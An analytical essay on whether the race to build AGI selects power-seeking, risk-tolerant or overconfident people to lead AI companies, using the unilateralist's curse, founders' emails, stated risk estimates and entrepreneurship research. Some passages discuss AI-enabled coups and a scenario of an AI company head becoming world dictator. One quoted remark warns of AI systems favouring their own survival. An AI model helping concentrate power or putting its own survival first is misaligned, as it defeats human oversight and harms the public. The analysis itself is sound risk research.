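# Whether racing to build AGI selects power-seeking, risk-tolerant people to lead AI companies

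## What does the argument claim, and whom is it about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models of their time, and several, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have made AGI their stated goal. About a dozen people lead these companies. Some writers on AI safety suspect that these leaders are unusual even among people who run large companies, because founding a company to build AGI and then beating rivals to it rewards people who believe they should be the ones to build it and who will accept large risks to do so.

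The argument is about selection, a process that changes which kinds of people hold a post without changing the people themselves. Alternatively, the race might push almost anyone in the post to behave the same way, in which case the leaders' character would hardly matter.

### The argument in four steps

The strong version of the argument allows that every AI company leader may sincerely want a good outcome. Suppose a few thousand people have the skill and contacts to start an AGI company, and all of them have heard that the technology could end in catastrophe. Most stay out for that reason. Those who go ahead think the danger is small, or that the risk is worth taking, or that the world is safer if they build AGI before someone worse does. Investors then put billions behind a few of them, and founders who voice doubts find it harder to raise money. Once several companies are racing, one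 that stops for six months to check its work loses customers and staff to those that carry on. Leaders who hand real authority to a board or a regulator are no longer fully in charge, so the people still in charge at the end are those who kept their power.

That story contains four separate claims.

1. Starting: people who found a company to build AGI want power more, tolerate more risk or overrate themselves more than people who could have founded one and did not.
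2. Rising: among those who work in such companies, the same traits help a person reach the top.
3. Winning: companies whose leaders have these traits tend to beat companies whose leaders lack them.
4. Keeping control: leaders with these traits are better at holding on to their authority when boards, investors, colleagues or governments try to take some of it.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. Founders might be very unusual people, but that might not matter, because companies replace founders. Google did something close to this in August 2026, when DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman of the unit. Its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over daily operations, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Or founders might be ordinary researchers who followed their curiosity, while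 promotion inside the companies favours whoever wants authority most.

A leader can be willing to take risks and still lose the race. Elon Musk is widely seen as bold, yet in August 2026 he reportedly renamed a group chat of his AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, 2026, relaying an account in the New York Times). He did not lack computing capacity. His AI company, xAI, reportedly used less than half the capacity of its Memphis data centre during 2025 (IBTimes UK, *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, 2026), and its new owner, SpaceX, now rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of the competitors it is trying to catch. One case is weak evidence of how risk-tolerant leaders do on average.

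Keeping control of a company may depend less on a founder's temperament than on voting rights, since a majority of the votes can keep even a cautious founder in charge for decades, while a reckless founder who lacks one can be removed in a weekend.

Some invented numbers show how strongly the result depends on how many steps hold. Suppose that 1 capable person in 10 has the trait, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that each step doubles the odds that whoever gets through has it. After four steps the odds are 16 to 9, so 64% of the people who end up in control have the trait. If one of the four steps has no effect, the figure is 47%. If one step halves the odds instead, it is 31%. Several weak filters can therefore have a large combined effect, which is probably the best thing about the argument. But the multiplication works only if all four steps sort people by the same trait, and it is far from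 obvious that they do.

The useful comparison is between the leaders of AI companies and the heads of other large, fast-growing companies, because it tests whether a race to AGI selects for power-seeking and risk tolerance more strongly than ordinary business does. The claim is close to trivial if the leaders are compared with the general public, since anyone who runs a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars probably wants authority more than most people do.

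### Wanting power, tolerating risk and being overconfident

Three traits are often confused in this argument. Power-seeking is wanting control over others or over outcomes, and acting to gain or keep it, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else. Risk tolerance is a willingness to accept a correctly perceived chance of serious loss for a chance of gain. Overconfidence is believing one's chances or judgement to be better than they are, so an overconfident person who is not risk-tolerant may still take a large risk because they think it is small.

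Three hypothetical chief executives each have a safety team that correctly puts the chance of disaster from the next model at 5%. All three train the model, so their actions look the same from outside, but their reasons differ. Anna believes the figure and thinks the benefits justify the risk. Boris thinks the true figure is nearer 0.1%, because his team always worries and things have always turned out fine. Clara believes the 5% figure and thinks the risk is too high, but she goes ahead because she wants to own the most powerful AI in the world and otherwise a rival will.

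They would respond to different remedies, though. Good evidence that the danger is real might stop Boris. It wouldn't stop Anna, who already accepts that the danger is real. She would stop only if the disaster became more likely, the prize became smaller, or someone with authority over her ordered her to stop. Clara might stop if every company agreed to hold back, provided she wants control in order to keep it from someone worse. If she wants control for its own sake, an agreement that leaves nobody in control wouldn't give her what she wants.

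In judging risk tolerance, it also matters whose loss is at stake. A founder who bets her savings on a company reveals something about how she treats her own losses, but much less about whether she would gamble with strangers' lives, which is what worries people about AGI.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre states the power-seeking part most directly. In Keep the Future Human, his essay against building AGI, he writes that "Each racer is banking on being the best holder of that power", and on being able to wield it for ostensibly benevolent reasons without losing it. This mixes two of the traits. The racers want power, at least as a means, and they hold a flattering belief about themselves. Taken literally, that belief can be true of at most one racer.

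A racer can reasonably reply that he only has to be better than whoever would otherwise get the power, not the best possible person to hold it. Four out of five racers can be right about that if the fifth is the worst of them and the most likely to win. So the belief that "it had better be me" doesn't by itself prove overconfidence, but it becomes suspicious when every racer holds it and each thinks a different rival is the worst.

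Aguirre's remark, which he applies to nations as well as companies, describes what the racers believe but not how people with that belief came to be the racers. One possible explanation is that few people who would like to answer to a broad public can raise enough capital to run a frontier company. This is plausible, but it is unclear what investors select for. It might be ambition, salesmanship, past success or connections, and they might select for the same things in someone who wanted to build rockets.

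Aguirre also describes a financial motive alongside the desire for power. He argues that AGI could replace workers outright, and that labour costs make up a substantial share of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion, so a company that captured even a fraction of those costs would earn trillions of dollars a year. A person could pursue that much money without being unusually hungry for power. If money explains most of the behaviour, the race is real but the argument misdescribes the people in it.

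### Selection and situational pressure

Motorcycle couriers in a big city ride fast and jump red lights. Perhaps the job attracts reckless people and puts off careful ones, which would be selection. Or the firm may pay by the delivery, and almost anyone who had to earn a living that way would start jumping lights within a month. That would be situational pressure, the effect of a job or a competition on the behaviour of whoever holds the job.

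A firm can tell selection from pressure by giving a careful rider the job and watching how they ride, or by paying its existing riders by the hour and seeing whether they slow down. The distinction matters because hiring other people is the remedy for a selection problem, but if the problem is pressure, anyone the firm hires will ride the same way until it changes the pay.

Pressure and selection can also reinforce each other. If careful riders earn too little and quit, the pressure has produced selection. After a year, the firm employs mostly reckless riders, even though it never set out to recruit them. If competition similarly punishes AI company leaders who slow down, those leaders could leave or lose influence, and the ones who remain would be those who never wanted to slow down.

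Google's handover is a rough test of what happens when the leader changes but the situation doesn't. About three months after taking over from Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that "being at the frontier is priority zero" and reiterated that AGI remained DeepMind's guiding ambition, as Mathur reported in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). The stated aim stayed the same under a new leader, as we would expect if situational pressure shaped it. But selection could also explain this. Kavukcuoglu joined DeepMind in 2012, before Google bought it, choosing to work at an AGI company when few people took AGI seriously, so he may have been selected in much the same way as Hassabis.

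OpenAI's own account leans towards competitive pressure as the explanation. An essay it published in late 2026 under the names of its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, calls for shared safety standards so that laboratories do not suffer for being more cautious, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). OpenAI adds that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A leader with a large appetite for risk would also find it convenient to blame the race, so this explanation warrants some skepticism. The pause is stronger evidence because OpenAI took an action that, if its account is right, helped its rivals.

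### Who the leaders are

The argument is usually made about founders, but by the end of 2026 the people leading AI companies had got their jobs in several ways.

| Company | In charge at the end of 2026 | Route to the post |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | Co-founder |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Co-founder |
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president | Appointed manager, at DeepMind since before Google bought it |
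| Google | Sundar Pichai, chief executive | Appointed manager |
| SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) | Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX | Founder of both xAI and SpaceX, which bought xAI |
| | Michael Nicolls, president of the AI division | Appointed manager |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | Co-founder |
| | Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer | Founder of Scale AI, in which Meta invested |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella, chief executive | Appointed manager |
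| | Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI | Appointed manager, earlier a co-founder of DeepMind |

Three smaller developers also belong in the same population. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023, Arthur Mensch co-founded Mistral the same year, and Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 after leaving OpenAI.

Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 but has led it only since 2019, the date given in HotNews.ro's *Confesiunea rară a lui Sam Altman* (2026), so he had to become its leader after helping to start it. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and in October Musk announced the new name SpaceXSI after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence", as Chu reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026). Because SpaceX was also Musk's company, he largely avoided the loss of control that founders usually fear from a sale. Wang moved to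 Meta to lead its superintelligence work after Meta made a multibillion-dollar investment in his data-labelling business, Scale AI, but he did not bring the company with him, according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026).

Of the six chief executives of whole companies in the table, four founded or co-founded the company they run, but only Altman, Amodei and Musk did so in order to build advanced AI. Zuckerberg co-founded a social network in 2004 and was already rich and running it when he turned to AGI. Pichai and Nadella rose through established firms. These last three men were not selected by the decision to start an AGI company, so only three of the argument's four steps apply to them. In the invented arithmetic above, dropping one step lowers the result from 64% to 47%.

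The table also leaves unclear whether the argument is about the head of an AI division or his boss. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai. Suleyman named alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, as his top priority in an interview covered by The Korea Times' *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity* (2026), and Wang has criticized the view that superintelligence is inevitable and safety the only problem left as "lazy thinking". Both men also report to a boss. If the boss wanted to go faster, the division head's caution would matter only as far as he could get the company to act on it, and selection for the top job would matter more than selection for his.

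### Why it matters who they are

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use AI to seize power. This is mainly because they would have access to the most capable systems. Forethought allows that leaders might consider seizing power only when a clear opportunity appears. Its warning would therefore stand even if the selection argument were wrong, but if that argument is right, the people with the opportunity to seize power are also the most likely to want it.

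People who lead AI companies have voiced this fear too. Altman wrote in September 2026 that AI progress could go very badly if power concentrated in a single person or company, according to The Free Press Journal. OpenAI's founders had expressed the same worry about one another in emails as early as 2017.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has relied most on the answer. It published a story in which the head of an AI company effectively becomes dictator of the world, and listed the assumptions the story needs. One is that the chief executive is "a power-hungry person" who takes the chance when it comes. The group does not defend this assumption and leaves readers to judge how dubious it is.

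Its members also guess at the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, given that AI systems do not themselves take over. Their guesses range from 2% to 20%. Any such guess includes an implicit estimate of character. If, for illustration, a chief executive who wanted to become dictator would succeed one time in five, a guess of 2% implies that one chief executive in ten would want to, and a guess of 20% implies that all of them would.

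## Who decides to start a company to build AGI?

The selection argument begins with the claim that founders differ from the people who could have started an AGI company but didn't. One possible difference is that the founders made a mistake the others avoided, which wouldn't require them to be more ambitious.

When any one of several parties can act alone, the one who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the value of acting. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They illustrate it with Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859, when Australia had almost no wild ones. Plenty of other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they became the country's most reviled pest.

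### The curse in numbers

Suppose N groups are each considering the same project, and each wants to go ahead only if the project's true value to the world, V*, is above zero. No group can observe V*, so each goes ahead if its estimate of V* is above zero. Each estimate equals V* plus an error that is as likely to be positive as negative and is independent of the other groups' errors. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the chance that any one group goes ahead with a harmful project is p = 1 − F(−V*), and the chance that at least one does is P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

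Suppose ten groups independently estimate the value of a project that is actually worth −1, and their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A group goes ahead only if its error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time, so a single group would probably leave the project alone. The probability that all ten leave it alone is 0.84^10, or about 18%, so there is an 82% chance that at least one goes ahead. The largest of the ten errors averages about +1.5, so the most optimistic group typically values this harmful project at about +0.5.

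A worse project can still be likely to go ahead if more groups consider it. If the true value is −2 and a hundred groups consider the project, at least one goes ahead 90% of the time. Having more groups doesn't make a good project less likely to happen, because only one group needs to recognize that it is good.

The model doesn't show whether AGI is a bad project. If its value is positive, the first founders were right and the people who stayed out were too timid. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, objects more broadly that acting alone has a good historical record, and Bostrom and colleagues partly concede this. Mavericks started much of what we now count as progress, and few of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would have voted to leak the Pentagon Papers. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that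 earlier societies deferred so heavily to authority that a bias towards acting alone did them good. The curse may therefore be real and still have been useful, but that is less reassuring for AGI, because nobody could reverse its worst outcome.

### What weakens it

Sharing information helps most. If the ten groups pooled their estimates and acted on the average, the chance of going ahead with the project worth −1 would fall from 82% to less than one in a thousand. In practice, people often still disagree after seeing the same facts. Three weeks after OpenAI's launch in December 2015, someone sent Elon Musk an essay arguing that its plan to publish its research openly might increase the danger to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, the leading scientist among them, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. "Yup", Musk answered.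 In this exchange, compiled in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, the two men discussed the criticism as a question of how much OpenAI would publish, and neither treated it as a reason to stop.

Correlated judgements also weaken the curse. AI researchers read the same papers and argue with the same people, so they probably make many of the same errors. If half of the variance in each group's error is common to all ten, the chance that somebody goes ahead drops to 54%. But when the common error is optimistic, nearly every group goes ahead.

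Anyone could afford rabbits, but a frontier AI company needs investors, who might provide a second opinion. If each of the ten groups must persuade its own investor, who makes an independent estimate with the same kind of error, the chance that the bad project starts falls to about 22%. But if all ten groups can pitch to the same ten investors, and each needs only one yes, the chance rises to 68%. Investors also tend to ask whether they will get their money back, which is different from whether the world will be better off. OpenAI hardly faced this check, because one of its founders, Musk, was also its backer of last resort. He thought announcing $100 million would look hopeless beside Google's and Facebook's spending, so he proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever nobody else provided.

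Founders could also correct for the curse. Bidders at auctions face a similar problem. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, so a sensible bidder bids less to allow for this. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the equivalent adjustment for groups that can act alone. If true values are themselves normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, a group that knows one other could act should go ahead only when its estimate is above 0.54. With four groups in total, the threshold rises to 1. The most optimistic of our ten groups, with an estimate of about +0.5, would usually stay out. This is why another reply, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, rejects the idea that the curse affects every kind of agent.

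Another of their remedies is a majority vote among everyone able to act. They notice that such a vote leaves out people who are unable to act only because they decided long ago that the project was a bad idea and never acquired the means. This matters a good deal for AGI, because a poll of the heads of frontier companies on whether to build it would exclude those people.

### Optimists and power-seekers

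Every group in the model wants what is best for the world, not power, and the groups disagree only about what is best. Of the three hypothetical chief executives, the curse selects for Boris, who thinks the danger is small, but not particularly for Clara, who wants to own the most powerful AI.

Strictly speaking, the model doesn't even select for optimistic people. The errors are random, so the people who go ahead happened to overrate this project but may not overrate the next. The model selects for a lasting trait only if we add that some people are habitually optimistic. Suppose one capable person in ten overrates every project by 1 on average. Each of these people has a 50% chance of going ahead with a project worth −1, compared with 16% for everyone else, so they make up 26% of those who go ahead. This roughly triples their odds, a stronger selection effect than the doubling assumed earlier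 for each step.

A love of power would have the same effect. Someone who would enjoy running the company enough to add 1 to its apparent value also goes ahead half the time. An endnote to an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) allows for self-interested people, who can go wrong because what suits them harms everyone else, or because they overestimate what they will gain. So we can infer very little about which trait was at work just from knowing that someone founded an AGI company. The reasons founders gave at the time are better evidence, but still not very good, because they were also trying to recruit people and raise money.

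### The reasons founders gave

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a non-profit would hold the technology on the world's behalf and the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works".

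A month later he proposed who should be in charge. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. That is a great deal of authority for five men to award themselves. On the other hand, Altman was proposing to share it, and he thought the person who ran the research team probably shouldn't sit on the board at all. (The founders' fight over who would control OpenAI came in 2017.)

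Musk's early reasons for co-founding OpenAI were mostly about DeepMind. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won, because he believed its philosophy was "one mind to rule the world". Two months later he wrote that he and his co-founders had created OpenAI to keep AI's power widely distributed, beyond the control of any one company or person.

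Musk gave a quite different account of rejoining the race with xAI. In June 2025, two years after founding the company, he said that he had dragged his feet on AI because he didn't want to "make Terminator real", and then realised "it's happening whether I do it or not". He preferred being a participant to being a spectator. He thought the result would most likely be good, but added that even if it weren't, he would like to be alive to see it. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes these remarks. They sound more like curiosity, or a dislike of being left out, and he doesn't claim that he would do the job better than anyone else.

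Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, makes the most explicit argument of this kind. It says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to those who care less. Ilya Sutskever told the Guardian that the beliefs and desires of the first AGIs would be extremely important, and that unless developers programmed them correctly, natural selection would favour systems that put their own survival first. He and his co-founders presented Safe Superintelligence as a laboratory with a single product, protected from short-term commercial pressure.

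### "Better us than them"

Most of these reasons depend on the same four claims: AGI is coming whether or not the founders build it, it matters who gets there first, the founders would handle it better than whoever would otherwise win, and their joining the race won't make it so much more dangerous that it cancels the benefit.

The third claim only compares the founder with rivals, and Altman's email likewise named an unacceptable builder but not an ideal one. A founder who believes only that they are safer than their rivals should be willing to step aside for somebody safer, or merge with them, whereas a founder who wants the position for its own sake would find a reason why the newcomer wasn't safe enough. That would be a fair test of character, but a founder who also judges who counts as safer can pass it without ever stepping aside, by deciding that nobody else is safer.

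The argument can also lead people to start new companies indefinitely. OpenAI's founders started it because they distrusted Google. Former OpenAI staff then started Anthropic, Musk started xAI, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence. Each new company gave the next founder another rival to improve on and made it slightly more likely that someone else would build AGI anyway. The first entrant needed a high opinion of the project or of itself, but later entrants could join even if they thought AGI was a terrible idea.

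Comparing oneself with rivals also makes the curse worse. In the original model, a project's value doesn't depend on who carries it out. Suppose instead that ten groups would all handle AGI equally well, but each makes an unbiased, noisy guess at whether it is safer than the others. Each has a 50% chance of concluding that it is, so if the guesses are independent, the probability that at least one group does is 99.9%.

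The physicist Joseph Rotblat reasoned in much the same way, and it is hard to see him as hungry for power. Bostrom and colleagues write that he realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he judged that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. If he was wrong, he misjudged his rival rather than himself, and the people who feared DeepMind in 2015 could have made the same mistake.

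### How dangerous the leaders say AGI is

If over-optimistic people start AGI companies, the founders should rate the danger lower than other experts do. Several founders have estimated it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Musk's estimate as 10–30% and that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as 10–25%. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a December 2024 survey, the largest recent body of expert opinion to compare with these estimates.

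| Who | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2015 | No figure; "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023 | 10–25% that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation |
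| Elon Musk, xAI | By August 2025 | 10–30% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Median 10%, mean 18%, for extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment |

The survey's averages come from a Czech news report, Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, which adds that 1,489 people answered this question. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for a similar question in 2023.

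Amodei's range therefore runs from the middle of the profession to the top quarter, and Musk's goes slightly further. By their stated estimates, these founders are no less worried about the danger than other researchers, which counts against the simplest version of the curse. They might still overrate the technology's benefits or their own ability to steer it, and a general estimate of danger wouldn't show either.

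The comparison is rough. Amodei's number should be higher than an extinction estimate from someone equally worried, because a civilisation-scale catastrophe covers more than extinction. Only about a tenth of the researchers contacted for the 2024 survey responded, and the most worried may have been the most likely to respond. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objected to how an earlier round framed the question. The exact wording seems to have a limited effect, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that three versions of the question all produced medians of 5% or 10% in 2023, but comparing versions can't correct for who chose to answer.

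Some people who have worked at the companies give higher figures than the companies' leaders. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, said it was above 10% within the next decade. People with high estimates are much more likely to publicise them, so these figures are weak evidence about whether leaders are less worried than is usual in their industry.

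The leaders may also not quite believe their own figures, which is one explanation *Making Sense of the Death Race* offers. In 2015, calling AI a threat to the world could attract funding from people who sincerely believed it, and it made the speaker sound visionary. Someone can also accept an argument in the abstract without expecting their own family to die. This seems psychologically plausible to me, but it makes the estimates nearly useless as evidence, because a low number would be read as complacency and a high one as insincerity.

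### Does building anyway show a taste for risk?

The risk a founder accepts by starting an AGI company is the difference between the chance of catastrophe if she starts it and the chance if she doesn't. Someone who builds AGI while putting the chance of catastrophe at 20% is therefore not necessarily extraordinarily tolerant of risk, because she may believe the chance would be about the same without her company.

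Suppose a founder thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if she stays out. If she enters, she has a one in four chance of getting to AGI first, in which case her care would lower the risk to 12%. The overall risk is then a quarter of 12% plus three quarters of 20%, or 18%, so even a very risk-averse person should enter. But suppose her entry makes her rivals hurry, raising the risk if one of them wins to 23%. The overall risk is then slightly more than 20%, and her attempt to reduce the danger has increased it. Whether she should enter therefore depends on differences of a few percentage points that nobody can measure, and she has a strong incentive to guess them in her own favour.

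A reluctant founder, who builds AGI only because others will, should want somebody to stop everyone at once, while a founder drawn to the risk should resist that. In his first email, Altman promised that the project would "aggressively support all regulation", which fits the reluctant founder, but a month later he suggested holding back a public letter on regulation until the project was under way. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development and Altman agreed with him, according to Smartmania. This also fits the reluctant founder, but a company gives up little by calling for a collective slowdown until somebody enacts one. Irving thought the call was too little. He said the companies exaggerate how much this is a coordination problem and could simply stop on their own.

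Irving's complaint applies more strongly to the early founders than to the late ones. With a dozen well-funded developers in the race, one company's withdrawal might well change little. In 2015 Altman named one rival, Google, so starting a second serious effort could have changed a lot. Amodei's comment on his estimate also sounds more like risk tolerance than resignation. He concluded that there is a 75% to 90% chance that "this technology is developed and everything goes fine!" Someone who saw AGI as an unavoidable disaster to be managed would probably not sound so cheerful.

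Other researchers seem less willing to go ahead. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a newer survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Respondents weren't asked whether anyone should have founded OpenAI, and they could favour slowing down and still want AGI to be built. Still, if their stated estimates of the danger are close to the leaders' but they prefer a slower pace, something other than those estimates explains the difference, perhaps risk tolerance or the fact that the researchers don't own the companies.

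### Money and status

On the most sceptical view, none of this requires a special drive for power. In the cynical version described in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an engineer at OpenAI may think that AI will probably kill everyone but that resigning wouldn't change the odds much. Her job also pays six or seven figures, and important people return her calls.

OpenAI's early pay is evidence against the simplest form of this theory. It first offered its founding team $175,000 a year each, then raised each salary by $100,000 the day after the launch. According to a message Brockman sent Musk in February 2016, Facebook had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI was trying to hire, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. These people weren't chasing the largest salary available, though they did get Y Combinator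 stock that might be worth much more later and a chance at scientific fame. Musk was offering to put in up to a billion dollars, so he plainly wasn't there for a salary. Money probably explains more about those who joined after ChatGPT, when investors were competing to fund anyone with a credible plan.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who think building superintelligence would kill everyone, find cynical explanations of why people are trying to build it somewhat overdone. They give more weight to wishful thinking and to a profession that has grown used to terrible odds of disaster. They expect the head of any bold new start-up to overestimate its chances, as people also do in experiments on market entry. "The difference with AI isn't that there are especially reckless people at the helm", they write, but that failure would be much worse.

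They do think one kind of selection took place, though. In their view, people who truly understood the threat never started AI companies, which left the field to people who could persuade themselves that all would be well. This is nearly true by definition, because they take starting a company as proof that the founder didn't understand. Testing it would require finding people who seriously considered founding an AGI company in 2015 and decided against it, and asking them why.

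## Do founders differ from other people in risk tolerance, confidence and narcissism?

Management researchers have for decades given personality tests to people who started businesses and people who didn't. *Personality Traits of Entrepreneurs* (Kerr, Kerr and Xu, 2017) reviews the studies published since 2000. The most useful comparisons for the selection argument are between founders and managers. Both groups direct staff and handle many tasks at once, so a difference between them probably has more to do with starting a company than with being in charge of one.

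### Risk tolerance

Entrepreneurs describe themselves as bolder than they are when real money is at stake. *Risk Uncertainty and Entrepreneurship* (2017) reports a large experiment in which entrepreneurs, managers and employees rated their own attitude to risk and made choices that affected what the experimenters paid them. The entrepreneurs rated themselves as less risk-averse than the other two groups did. In the paid choices, they were less loss-averse than the other groups but did not differ in risk aversion or in ambiguity aversion, which is a dislike of gambles with unknown odds.

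Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Suppose a coin toss wins €150 on heads and loses €100 on tails. Someone who counts every lost euro double values the toss at −€25 and refuses it. Someone who counts every lost euro as 1.3 euros values it at +€10 and accepts. These two people might still make the same choice between a certain €50 and an even chance of €100, because neither option involves a loss.

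Lower loss aversion is a form of risk tolerance, so the experiment gives the argument some support. But the players risked only small losses of their own. The odds in building AGI are also unknown, and the entrepreneurs were no more comfortable with unknown odds than the other participants.

Older studies also reached different answers with different tests. Brockhaus found in 1980 that entrepreneurs and managers were equally inclined to take risks, but Sexton and Bowman found in 1983 and 1984 that entrepreneurs were more inclined to take them, using a different test. Stewart and Roth pooled 12 studies in 2001 to resolve the conflict, and Miner and Raju published a reply in 2004. Pooling can't easily settle such a disagreement because, if the tests measure different things, the average depends on how many studies used each one.

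The German evidence is better in one respect because it comes from following people over time. Kerr and colleagues report that Caliendo and colleagues used ten rounds of a national household survey, from 2000 to 2009, and found that more risk-tolerant people were more likely to become self-employed later. This makes it less likely that running a business had made them risk-tolerant, but it doesn't prove that risk tolerance led them to start one. People from rich families can more easily afford both to take risks and to start companies, so in a study that doesn't measure wealth, an effect of wealth can look like an effect of risk tolerance. Most self-employed people are also very different from the founders of frontier AI companies.

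*Seeing Differently, Acting Differently?* (2002), an experiment on a more relevant population, compared some of America's most successful entrepreneurs with managers of comparable large companies. The two groups perceived the risk and potential of new ventures differently. Willingness to take risks influenced which ventures people chose, but so did the skills they would bring to a particular market. Some of what looks like a taste for risk may therefore be a different estimate of the risk. That would make a founder more like Boris, the hypothetical chief executive who thought the danger was small, than like Anna, who accepted the danger and went ahead.

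### Achievement and power

Founders differ more clearly from managers in their need for achievement, the desire to accomplish difficult things and master skills. In a later meta-analysis of 18 studies with 3,272 people in total, Stewart and Roth found that entrepreneurs had a stronger need for achievement than managers. The gap was considerably larger when they compared managers only with entrepreneurs who had founded their firms.

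Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Zhao and Seibert combined 23 studies and found founders more open and more conscientious than managers, and about equally extraverted. Within conscientiousness, founders scored higher on achievement but were no more dependable. Founders were also less agreeable, which matters more for the selection argument because agreeableness includes trust, modesty and concern for others. But Kerr and colleagues call that difference quite small.

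In Rauch and Frese's 2007 meta-analysis, traits suited to running a business had a correlation of .247 with creating one, based on 47 studies with 13,280 people. That figure is adjusted for imprecise measurement. Less relevant traits had a correlation of .124.

If the groups being compared are the same size, a correlation of .247 means that the average founder scores about half a standard deviation above the average non-founder. A randomly chosen founder would outscore a randomly chosen non-founder about 64% of the time. 22% of founders would score as high as the top 10% of non-founders, so their odds of scoring that high are about 2.5 times those of non-founders. The doubling assumed in the invented four-step arithmetic is therefore realistic for a trait of this kind.

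But the traits behind this figure include need for achievement, belief in one's own ability, innovativeness and need for autonomy, none of which is a desire to control other people. Someone who wants autonomy wants to be free of a boss, which is possible in a company with no employees. A scientist might found an AGI laboratory to solve a famous problem and be content for someone else to run it. So this evidence shows that founders are ambitious, but very little about whether they seek power.

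Even the finding on achievement doesn't hold in every study. Hansemark followed students from a Swedish entrepreneurship programme for 11 years and compared them with a matched group. Need for achievement didn't predict which men or women would start a business. An internal locus of control, the belief that one's decisions determine what happens in one's life, predicted this for men but not women.

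### Confidence

Founders generally have more confidence in their business abilities than other people. Cassar and Friedman studied 431 Americans who were trying to start a business and compared them with working-age people in general. More confident people were more likely to be trying to start a business, and more likely to get one running.

Founders' confidence may be justified, since people who are good at selling, managing and raising money ought to know it. Miao and colleagues combined 26 studies and found a modest correlation (.309) between founders' confidence in their entrepreneurial abilities and their firms' performance. The questionnaires measure only how able people think they are, so researchers can't use them to identify who is overconfident.

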